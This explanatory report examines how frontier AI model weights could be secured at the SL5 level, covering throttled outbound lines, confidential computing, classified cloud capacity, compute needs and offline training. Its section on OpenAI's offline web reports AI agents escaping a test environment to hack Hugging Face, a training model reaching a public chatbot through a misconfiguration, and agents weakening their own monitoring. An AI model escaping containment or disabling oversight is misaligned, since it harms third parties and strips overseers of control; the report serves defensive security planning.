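An attacker who can spend years on an operation can wait 93 days, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would not be enough on its own. The developer would have to choose a slower line or catch the theft in progress. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to set the limit according to the size of the model and the threat they face. They also call for monitoring for unusual traffic and data hidden inside legitimate messages.

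The draft states its main assumption, that protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If that is false, the developer needs other controls. It would be false for a small model, since one with 10 billion weights could be copied out in about 22 hours at 1 megabit per second. It would also be false for a lab that needed a great deal of output. Sending 10 million tokens a second takes 320 megabits per second, and at that rate a trillion-weight model could be copied out in about seven hours.

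A lab can reduce the output it needs to send out of the enclave. Proposed ways to do this include moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, or removing a model's intermediate reasoning and sending only its answers. A protected model could also send out brief experiment plans for less capable models outside to carry out.

The limit does little to protect training methods. Thiergart noted in a May 2025 talk that these may take only a couple of lines of code, and a 10-kilobyte file would cross the 1-megabit line in less than a tenth of a second. A thief could also collect a model's answers and train a cheaper imitation on them, a technique called distillation. The line could carry 2.7 billion tokens of these answers a day.

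*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), mentions that some high-security AI data centers can limit how fast data moves in and out.

### Trusting the operator less

Confidential computing moves much of a customer's trust from the cloud's software and staff to the processor. The processor runs a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the operating system and the cloud's operators cannot read.

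The customer needs proof that the protected area is genuine before it sends anything valuable there. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how this works in the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from the company OPAQUE:

1. The weights arrive encrypted, and the program that wants to use them asks a key broker for a single-use challenge.
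2. The processor, and the GPU if the owner requires it, signs a statement that links the challenge to a measurement of the software now running.
3. The broker checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the hardware's certificates, and makes sure the statement is fresh.
4. If everything matches the owner's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

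OPAQUE reports that it has run this exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public test suite is weaker evidence because its 91 checks use made-up certificates and skip the GPU's cryptography, so they confirm only that the protocol's logic works. Better software also can't protect the design from an attacker who extracts a chip's secret key, because the attacker's signatures would look exactly like the chip's. Researchers have already demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this kind.

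Cloud companies are starting to sell controls that limit their own access to customers' data. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs for AI, has announced that customers can keep their own encryption keys and must authorize any access by its support staff. It also intends to add Nvidia's third generation of confidential computing, which covers processors, GPUs and the links between them, on hardware due in the last quarter of 2026. That addition is only a plan in a press release, and it applies to a connected commercial cloud rather than an isolated region.

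Thiergart and colleagues identify three gaps in the chips on sale when they wrote:

- On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checking depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor. An attacker who broke that environment could undermine the GPU's protection too.
- Manufacturers don't claim that confidential computing withstands physical attacks, while SL5 assumes an attacker who may get an insider into the building.
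- No current chip prevents a composition attack, in which someone combines several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

CoreWeave's announcement is mostly relevant to the links between chips, which SL5 also requires developers to encrypt. The announcement gives no indication that the new GPUs would work independently of the main processor.

There are two possible remedies for composition attacks. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the chip's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, and the customer doesn't have to trust the main processor. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing, either separately or together. That wouldn't require a new chip, but it would complicate the developers' own software. New security features have to be designed into a chip before manufacturing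 starts, so a lab that wants them in 2028 has to persuade its supplier years ahead.

### Could a tenant accept the provider's control plane?

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared AI data centers. Users want privacy, the model's owner wants to protect its weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from either. When one company uses a region only for training, it is both the user and the model's owner, so the only two parties are the company and the cloud provider.

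Complete confidential computing would remove much of the control plane's power over weights. An intruder could still attach a disk of saved weights to a machine they controlled, but the key broker would not release the decryption key to unapproved software. This protection works only if the tenant runs the broker and signs the approved code. If the provider's identity system determined who could change the broker's rules, the intruder could change them.

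SL5 covers sabotage as well as theft, and whoever ran the control plane could still interrupt a training run or delete saved weights. A tenant could keep spare copies somewhere the provider can't reach, but FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. Every spare therefore needs the same protection as the original.

Attackers could also get in through the baseboard management controller, a small processor on each server that lets administrators restart the machine and install firmware remotely. It runs independently of the main operating system. Guo and Tomlinson list several known weaknesses in these controllers, including ways to take full control of them remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, recommends treating the networks that connect them as "Tier-0", the most sensitive part of the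 data center.

The draft SL5 standard rules out a control plane in the commercial cloud, since the SL5 Network can't have outside connections, but it doesn't obviously rule out one that the provider runs inside the network, as in an air-gapped region. The provider's staff would then need the same vetting as the developer's, or a vetted escort whenever they entered the secure rooms.

A company that mostly fears criminals or a curious operator could reasonably accept a provider-run control plane now, if it used confidential computing and held its own keys. Security gaps in current chips make this too risky against the attacker that SL5 assumes. With better chips, the provider could assign and repair machines while the tenant kept control of the keys, the code signing and the enclave's outbound line, though the provider could still stop the tenant's work.

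### Proposals for reaching SL5

In its 2024 report, RAND rated the feasibility of 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were then between SL2 and SL3, and that perhaps a few had started on SL4, based on her informal impression from working with the companies.

Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's report, has since argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies won't close the gap by themselves. The reasons are partly economic. A company bears only some of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts its model, and it falls behind its competitors if it alone pays for strong security. Nevo also writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

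Nevo therefore proposes a national effort led from the White House, with work on software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared security services. Some of the tasks would need powers or knowledge that companies lack:

- The NSA would help AI companies search their code for flaws, and the defense research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software.
- The government would release some of its own technology for making hardware resistant to tampering, which it has so far been reluctant to share.
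- Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state might, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials.

Nevo proposes starting with pilot sites that would run finished models but not pretrain new ones. These sites could also take in a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo also wants officials to study whether existing government and commercial facilities, which might include classified regions, could be converted.

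RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for smaller SL5 facilities that only run trained models, and says they can be built today with proven technology. They would use data diodes, devices that physically limit data to flowing in one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. The design also requires limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access. Those restrictions suit a finished model much better than a training project, whose engineers change their software constantly. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so the paper doesn't show that SL5 training is close.

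Lower security levels are much easier to reach than the highest. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organized crime and insiders, and estimates that a company could introduce them in six to 12 months.

Suitable rules are also scarce. FAI surveyed widely used security standards and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. Ordinary data centers inspect traffic at the border, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between chips inside it, too fast for security tools to keep up. The standards also don't treat checkpoints or training runs as things to protect. FAI recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven set of controls, such as NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The SL5 paper does this with the same catalogue. IL6 is also based on SP 800-53, so an IL6 authorization probably has some of the same gaps.

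NIST's draft SP 800-239 is a step toward filling the gap. Guo and Tomlinson published it in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. They divide an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and compare the risks with those of scientific supercomputers. They recommend closer monitoring, confidential computing, human approval of critical actions, and "zero trust", which means checking every request, even from inside the network.

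The NIST draft is much less demanding than the SL5 one. It leaves buildings, staff and most of the supply chain to a related project, and offers basic recommendations instead of requirements. It also doesn't automatically apply to national security systems, which presumably include the classified regions. Its advice on monitoring may also be hard to carry out. Guo and Tomlinson themselves warn that the size and speed of AI clusters make it very difficult to detect anomalies as they happen.

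In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects the NIST draft to matter even though following it is voluntary, because earlier NIST publications later became conditions of government contracts. The firm also notes that the draft places more duties on data center operators than on their tenants. A cloud provider that wanted federal AI business might therefore have to meet a later version even if its customers didn't ask for SL5.

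### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can keep out a capable state's agents, and ask whether government help is necessary. They also ask whether it means much for a company to certify its own secure rooms. Skepticism about self-certification seems right, because the security chief who signs the certificate works for the company that is in a hurry to start training. Classified regions have an advantage in both vetting and certification.

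Isolation doesn't solve the problem of poisoned training data. The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a staging area and screen it for content meant to corrupt a model, but it acknowledges that the best available screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker and that solving the problem depends on research breakthroughs. A classified region that imported the same data would face the same risk, since a cross-domain solution that checks files for malware is unlikely to recognize a poisoned training example.

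Version 0.1 also leaves open whether any encrypted link between distant sites can withstand a top state attacker, even with two makes of encryptor. It doesn't settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how much shielding the racks need, or how to separate power and cooling that several secure areas share. These questions directly affect construction, so a provider that built an SL5 region to version 0.1 might have to rebuild parts of it to meet a later version.

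The most serious doubt is whether researchers could still do their work. Thiergart said in 2025 that the strict compartments typical of government security programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that she didn't know whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all. The draft's looser outer network is an attempt to solve the productivity problem, but no frontier lab has publicly tested it at scale.

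## Is there enough isolated computing capacity to train a frontier model?

The providers and their government customers have not published how many AI chips the isolated regions hold. If Amazon completes its announced plans, its classified regions will have enough chips to repeat the largest training run with a public estimate, provided that enough of the chips are in one cluster. The regions would probably still be too small for later frontier runs.

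### What one training run needs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to produce a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released the model in 2025. There are informal guesses for the closed models of 2026, but apparently no estimates from Epoch.

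Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of that size in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The chips must together perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations every second. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run needs about 64,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network equipment, the cluster needs about 130 megawatts.

These assumptions fit the newest hardware fairly well. Analysts often count capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an older GPU with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips run well below their peak in training because they spend time waiting for data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers get 15 to 35 percent of the peak in pretraining, the long first stage of training, on a version of the H100 with slower links. At 35 percent,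 about three H100-equivalents deliver the assumed speed.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its computing equipment can draw about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about 630 watts per H100-equivalent.

A second estimate gives a similar total. Epoch AI calculates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Over 90 days, that averages about 114,000 H100s drawing 144 megawatts, including cooling. The close match is partly luck. Epoch's figures imply that each H100 ran at 57 percent of its peak, far above the range Denain and Wu use. Either one of the figures is wrong or xAI used a faster, less precise number format for some of the work. Epoch warns that both figures rest largely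 on xAI's vague public statements.

Developers get even less of their chips' peak performance in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Denain and Wu assume a figure of at most 20 percent. A run that relies heavily on reinforcement learning therefore needs more chips for the same number of operations.

Epoch estimates that frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continues from Grok 4, a frontier run would be five times larger than Grok 4's in mid-2026 and 25 times larger in mid-2027.

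| Size of run | Chips for 90 days | Power for 90 days | Power if the run takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 64,000 | 130 MW | 32 MW |
| 5 times larger | 320,000 | 640 MW | 160 MW |
| 25 times larger | 1.6 million | 3.2 GW | 790 MW |

These power figures leave out cooling and electrical losses, which typically add 20 to 40 percent at peak.

The trend may not have held. Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, so either developers are keeping larger runs secret or growth has slowed. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need more than either.

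Better chips will also reduce the power each run needs. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Each megawatt at the leading sites therefore supports roughly 40 percent more computing every year. On hardware two years newer, the largest run in the table would need about 1.6 gigawatts instead of 3.2.

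A developer with too few chips could also let them run longer. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum. A company racing its competitors would dislike a year-long run because its rivals could finish several shorter runs in that time with newer methods. A government that cared more about security than about being first might accept it.

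### Experiments and serving

The final training run uses a small part of a laboratory's computing. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to testing new methods, generating training data, and training models that the companies never released.

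A 130-megawatt cluster running for 90 days does as much work as a 32-megawatt cluster running all year. If the final run took 9.6 percent of the laboratory's research computing, the laboratory would need about 330 megawatts all year. At MiniMax's share, it would need 140 megawatts. For a run five times larger, it would need between 700 megawatts and 1.7 gigawatts. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because Denain and Wu measured spending rather than operations and had data on only three companies.

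Much of this work could happen outside the Weight Enclave, but it would still need isolated computing on the wider SL5 Network.

Serving a model to users takes about as much computing as developing it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving, and had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year, up from 0.6 a year earlier. SpaceXAI had the least computing of the five American laboratories in that comparison, equivalent to about 615,000 H100s. An isolated region used only for development could do without the capacity for serving, but the developer would have to copy the weights elsewhere to reach its users.

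### Amazon's plans for its government regions

In November 2025, Amazon announced what appears to be the largest published plan for secure government computing. It promised to spend up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, starting construction in 2026. Agencies would get Amazon's SageMaker service for training models, its Trainium chips and Nvidia hardware.

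MeriTalk noted that Amazon gave no locations or detailed construction schedule. Amazon also has not said how it will divide the capacity among the three kinds of region, how much it has built, or whether the 1.3 gigawatts include cooling. If they do, about 1.1 gigawatts would be left for computing equipment. By late 2026, there was no public sign that any of the capacity was running.

The total covers two Top Secret regions, two Secret regions and two GovCloud regions, which are not air-gapped. If Amazon divided the capacity equally, each region would get about 220 megawatts. That is enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in 90 days, but a run five times larger would take nearly nine months. Nothing Amazon has published rules out putting most of the capacity in one region instead.

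A developer could not simply combine the regions. A cross-domain solution between the Secret and Top Secret networks would have to inspect everything the chips exchange during training, which would be far too slow.

An AI company would also have to compete for the new capacity with the existing and future government customers Amazon is building it for. Intelligence agencies can receive up to $1 billion in credits for moving their work to AWS by October 2030, according to Infobae's *AWS invertirá USD 1.000 millones para llevar inteligencia artificial a la seguridad* (2026). A laboratory that asked for most of a region for three months would probably need the government to give its training run priority.

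A second announcement, from August 2026, is more useful for judging air-gapped capacity. Amazon and Nvidia plan to build "AI factories" for the US government with 100,000 GPUs for work at IL6 and above, which excludes GovCloud. If all the GPUs were in one cluster and matched the chip in the example above, they could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 58 days. A run five times larger would take nearly ten months, and one 25 times larger would take about four years.

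The companies have not said where these GPUs will go, when they will arrive or whether any single site will hold them all. It is also unclear whether they are part of the 1.3 gigawatts. ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* lists three generations of Nvidia chips for Amazon's wider expansion but doesn't specify which of them the government will get. The later generations would train a model faster.

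### Other government capacity

CoreWeave, the GPU rental company, wants to enter the same market with Leidos, a large defense and intelligence contractor. CoreWeave (2026) announced on July 30 that it plans to run its cloud in data centers accredited as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which ICD 705 governs. CoreWeave would supply the computing, storage and networking, and Leidos would support accreditation and handle integration with agencies' systems. The planned services include both training and running models.

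CoreWeave already builds large clusters for AI companies and would bring the same technology into classified buildings, but the announcement gives no capacity, site or opening date. The two companies say the amount of computing will depend on agencies' missions and federal appropriations. Congress and the agencies would therefore have to pay for a frontier-scale cluster before CoreWeave built one.

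Constantin (2026) argues in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that clearance rather than chips limits the project. That is plausible for a cloud that serves analysts with a few thousand GPUs, but at several hundred thousand GPUs, chips and electricity would also be constraints.

The Energy Department has run large classified computers for decades, mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 accelerator chips and draws roughly 30 megawatts. It shows that the government can operate tens of thousands of these chips in a classified setting. But it draws less than a quarter of the power required in the 90-day Grok 4 example, and the weapons program already uses it.

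The department also has land. Kimani (2026), in *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*, describes a private 1.8-gigawatt AI campus planned for the department's former uranium enrichment site at Paducah, Kentucky. The energy company NextEra would build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and a large battery system to supply it. The developers aim to finish in 2032. Kimani mentions no plan to make the campus classified.

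The US Army is offering land on similar terms. Soha's *Bị người dân khắp nơi xua đuổi, các trung tâm dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese report from December 2026, describes a tender for long leases at bases that include Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and Tooele Army Depot. Bidders who want to build a data center must also build its power supply. In March the Army reached conditional agreements for commercial data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. A base offers space, guarded gates and usually fewer neighbors who might object, but it doesn't provide a separate control plane or accredited buildings.

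### What limits growth

Epoch finds that commercial developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, frontier runs will be 25 times as large by the end of that time. Each extra year spent on secure construction and accreditation adds another fivefold increase. A secure site planned around today's largest runs could therefore be too small for frontier work when it opens.

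Some of that extra time would go into the building, because a large AI cluster puts unusual demands on an ICD 705 room. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a 640-megawatt cluster has to bring in that much power and remove about as much heat through a perimeter meant to block sound, radio signals and people. Builders have to protect every opening for a pipe, duct or cable, and put filters on power lines because they can carry signals out.

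SL5's shielded racks make the problem worse. At 72 chips per rack, a common size for Nvidia's recent systems, the 320,000-chip run would need about 4,400 racks. Power, coolant and network links would have to pass through each rack's shielding without weakening it. The links between racks are the hardest to redesign, because any delay there slows the whole run. Technicians would also have to open and reseal the shielding every time they replaced a failed part.

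Costs for accredited AI data centers are hard to find, so commercial costs are a starting point. Epoch puts the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Amazon's government plan comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt if the company spends the full $50 billion. The 20 percent difference does not isolate the cost of security, because Amazon has not itemized its budget, part of the money is for unclassified GovCloud, and the chips may be newer and more expensive than those in New Carlisle.

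Prices for secure offices would be an even worse guide to the cost of a secure data center. Builders usually quote them by floor area, whereas a data center's cost depends mostly on its chips and power supply. Security costs would grow with the number of racks and openings rather than with floor area. Since chips cost about the same in any building, even doubling construction costs might raise the total only modestly. Building times are harder to extrapolate than costs, because no published project has put hundreds of megawatts of AI chips through this kind of accreditation.

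Commercial developers can get around the limits of any one site by spreading a training run over several. According to Epoch, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The draft SL5 standard requires each Weight Enclave to be in one facility, which rules out this option if the standard treats the weights of an unfinished model as protected. In that case, the capacity of the largest single enclave matters more for SL5 training than a provider's total capacity.

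Few sites are big enough to train a frontier model. In November 2026 the three largest AI data centers that Epoch tracks were New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Epoch estimates that such figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

Each of these sites could probably complete a training run five times larger than Grok 4's in 90 days or slightly longer if its owner used the whole site for it, which owners often don't. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. With the chips assumed here, it would need about 128 days for a run 25 times larger than Grok 4's. An enclave that kept up with the frontier would have to be one of the largest data centers in the world. Campuses of this size consist of several buildings, which might not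 count as one facility.

Chips are the last constraint. Amazon plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs worldwide in 2027 and 2028, twenty times the number it has promised for IL6 and above. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the rate at which frontier training runs have grown. A government could give secure sites priority, but commercial laboratories would then get fewer chips. SL5 chips are not on sale yet, so a site filled with current GPUs might have to replace them.

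### Three ways to get a large isolated cluster

The quickest way to start is to use an existing classified region, which already has the network, control plane, cleared staff and authorization. AWS has begun to admit companies as well as agencies. In *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, Konkel (2026) reported in June that the new service lets defense contractors run their own classified work on the infrastructure that the Defense Department uses, in a physically and logically separate environment. AWS handles the authorization, and Northrop Grumman is the first partner.

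A frontier laboratory would still need a government sponsor, and its work would have to fit within the region's spare computing capacity. Existing regions therefore suit smaller jobs, such as adapting a finished model to classified data. The 100,000 planned GPUs might one day allow a full training run, but that run would probably be well behind the frontier by then.

Building a new isolated region for one laboratory avoids the shortage of space. Designers could include the inner enclave, shielded racks and slow outbound line from the beginning, and the laboratory wouldn't share its control plane with other customers. AWS already sells similar dedicated infrastructure, called AWS AI Factories. NVIDIA, one of the suppliers, claims that customers will be able to train and deploy "massive models" on it while keeping control of their data. Neither company has announced an AI Factory that is both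 air-gapped and large enough for a frontier training run.

A new region would take the longest. Commercial developers take two years to build a gigawatt of capacity, so a project approved at the start of 2027 would open in 2029 at the earliest, and later if accreditation caused delays. Financing could also be difficult. Kimani reports that banks spent more than six months trying to sell the debt for two OpenAI data center campuses because investors were wary of buildings that depend on a single AI tenant. A region designed around one laboratory's security needs would be even harder to rent to someone else. Epoch, however, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. A government guarantee to use the site would help in either case.

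A commercial site converted for isolated training would already have the chips and power, which are the hardest parts to obtain. Its owner could disconnect it from the internet within days and install a separate control plane and identity system much sooner than anyone could build a new campus. Those steps would stop many attackers. The later steps would take longer, because workers would have to rebuild walls and openings, shield the racks and reroute cooling around equipment already in place. It would also be hard to establish who had handled the building and hardware before the conversion, and a foreign state might have planted devices during construction.

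The lost computing time would be expensive. The performance per dollar of AI chips now improves by about 49 percent a year, so after a year idle, a converted site's chips would deliver only about two-thirds of the computing that the same money could then buy. An owner could limit the loss by converting one building at a time while the others kept running. One 130-megawatt building would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

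For protection against criminals and most remote attacks, converting existing clusters is the best option in the next two years, because the clusters are already built and this level of protection doesn't require SL5 construction. For SL5, a new site is more realistic, even though it would open later, because no one can secure a building's construction after it is finished.

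## Can frontier models be developed and served without an internet connection?

Developers can train a frontier model without a live internet connection. OpenAI has done so since October 1, 2026, though its researchers still direct the work from outside the cluster. A full air gap would hinder development more, mainly by slowing down experiments. Serving the public from behind an air gap is probably impractical, because a connection fast enough to serve millions of users would also be fast enough for an attacker to steal the weights.

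The table follows a hypothetical model with a trillion weights through its development in an air-gapped region. The volumes are rough estimates.

| Step | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data and code | 120 terabytes of text, and far more with images and video; gigabytes of software per update | Nothing |
| Pretraining | Occasional software fixes | A few hundred megabytes of measurements a day, if anyone outside needs them |
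| Reinforcement learning | 100 terabytes of saved web pages; people's ratings of answers | Several gigabytes of answers, if people outside rate them |
| Experiments | Kilobytes to megabytes of code each | Kilobytes to gigabytes of results each |
| Evaluation | Megabytes to gigabytes of tests | Scores, and perhaps sample answers |
| Delivery to users | Users' questions, if the model stays inside | 1 terabyte of weights, or a constant stream of answers |

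### Data, code and pretraining

A training set of 30 trillion text tokens, at about four bytes per token, would take up 120 terabytes and fit on six large hard drives. A 10-gigabit line could carry it into the region in a little over a day. Images and video take up much more space. Ten petabytes of them would take three months over the same line, so a developer might prefer to bring in 500 drives.

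None of this needs an outbound connection. Internet-connected machines can collect the data and send it in through a data diode, which allows transfer in only one direction. Screening the data first, as the draft SL5 standard requires, adds some delay. Researchers can't fetch a missing dataset immediately, but a developer can reduce this problem by importing more data than it expects to use, since storage is cheap compared with AI chips.

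Software takes up less space but is harder to manage. AI engineers routinely install open-source packages from public websites, and one package often depends on dozens of others. In an isolated region, they need local copies of all the packages they use and everything those packages depend on. If one is missing or is the wrong version, a job may have to wait for the next delivery. Importing packages automatically would shorten the wait, but it would also let in malicious code faster.

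Pretraining is the easiest step to isolate. The chips read data that is already in the region and exchange results with each other. Engineers regularly save the state of the run so that they can restart it after a failure, and these files can stay in the region. For a model with a trillion weights, each complete save takes about 14 terabytes, because it includes extra values that the training algorithm needs to resume.

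Engineers also monitor measurements such as the model's error rate and the temperature of the chips. If the cluster recorded 10,000 numbers every ten seconds, it would produce about 350 megabytes a day, which even a very slow line could carry to an office elsewhere.

Pretraining becomes harder to isolate when a developer spreads it over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Epoch doubts that the power plants in this plan would have the capacity ready, but thinks companies could find as much power nearby.

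Private fiber is separate from the internet, so a developer could run such a network offline. It couldn't connect Weight Enclaves this way, because the draft standard forbids network links between them. Sites that train one model together have to combine their changes to the weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, every site would send about 2 terabytes per exchange. Training methods that combine the changes less often would reduce the traffic, but couriers carrying drives would still be far slower than the links developers use today.

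### OpenAI's offline web

Reinforcement learning creates a stronger need for the internet. Developers want to sell agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, and an agent has to practice using websites. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI considers live access useful for teaching these skills, but says it gives a capable, misaligned agent (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) opportunities to affect systems beyond the company's control.

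In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI tightened its controls, but on September 20 a model in training exploited a misconfiguration and reached a public chatbot.

OpenAI's staff received an alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, but the model continued for nearly two and a half hours before someone stopped it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

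OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, says the company now trains its frontier models without internet access. OpenAI based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. In other words, it can't yet rely on models to behave safely, on monitors to stop them in time, or on other people's websites to withstand attacks from the models.

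OpenAI replaced the live web with what it calls an "offline world" of indexed and saved web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents still get browsers, programming environments and tools for operating a computer, but may communicate only with approved agents. OpenAI says that training and "most evaluation" don't require live access.

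A billion saved web pages of 100 kilobytes each would take up about 100 terabytes, roughly as much as the text for pretraining. Saved pages are probably good enough for learning to search and read. They are less useful for tasks that need a website to respond, such as booking a flight or correcting a rejected form. For those, developers have to build a working imitation of the site, and the agent learns only the site behavior they thought to include.

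Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training offline reduces performance. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, which relays a TechCrunch article, says the effectiveness of the approach compared with live access is unknown. OpenAI sells agents that browse the web, so its willingness to train them offline is good evidence that the loss is tolerable. But it plans to restore broader access when its safeguards are good enough, which suggests that it expects some loss.

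The burdens OpenAI describes are mostly delays and extra computing. In August, it wrote that tighter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and then reviewed each type of work separately. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a later statement from OpenAI that it has reserved "substantial compute" for continuous attacks on its own defenses. According to Clubic, those attacks used hundreds of billions of tokens during the September pause.

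Most of this money and time went into general security work, so the totals are a poor guide to what disconnection alone would require. The schedule is more informative, because OpenAI moved frontier training offline within about three months of the July incident without building a new data center.

Some reinforcement learning also relies on people who compare a model's answers. A million comparisons between pairs of 1,000-token answers would involve about 8 gigabytes of text. Contractors could do this work inside the region, but they would need vetting. If they worked outside, the answers would have to leave the region, and a competitor who obtained them could use them to train a model that imitates the original.

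### Why offline training is not an air gap

OpenAI's rule limits what a model can reach from inside the cluster, but an air gap also limits who can reach the cluster from outside. Clubic reports that OpenAI's researchers still run their experiments remotely. A hacker who stole a researcher's credentials might therefore be able to get in the same way, though they would still face permission checks and monitoring.

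OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says that network and cloud perimeters cut the entire cluster off from the internet. Such a perimeter differs from an air gap because it normally consists of settings in the provider's control plane or in network equipment. Someone with enough authority could change those settings, or get them wrong, as happened in September. An air-gapped region has no connection that a wrong setting could open.

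A connected cluster also tends to depend on outside services unrelated to browsing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept some connections for measurements, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When OpenAI had its own agents attack the system, they found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened the restrictions.

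OpenAI says its agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is the company's judgment of its own system, and it depends partly on those monitors. Clubic reports that in early October, two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring during ordinary programming tasks because they took their instructions as permission to do so.

A region with its own control plane and identity system would run authentication and logging inside the region. A flaw in one of those services could still let a model move around the region, but wouldn't give it access to the internet. Full isolation therefore helps contain a misbehaving model as well as keep thieves out.

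OpenAI could also apply the offline training rule without requiring clearances, moving its researchers into secure rooms, or taking over its cloud providers' work. This is an advantage for a developer that mainly wants to stop its agents from attacking other companies. A developer worried about a foreign intelligence service would still need the other separations.

### What researchers would lose

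Experiments move little data across the air gap but cross it very often. In a post on X quoted by UNN, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer explained that training runs need many kinds of resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. He was answering people who asked why the company didn't simply unplug its models.

Suppose 2,000 researchers each submit ten changes a day to an isolated network, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each change. The lab would need more than 200 full-time reviewers, and five minutes is too short to find a carefully hidden back door. So a lab can't have people inspect every change at the outer boundary. It has to let researchers work inside that boundary or rely on automated checks.

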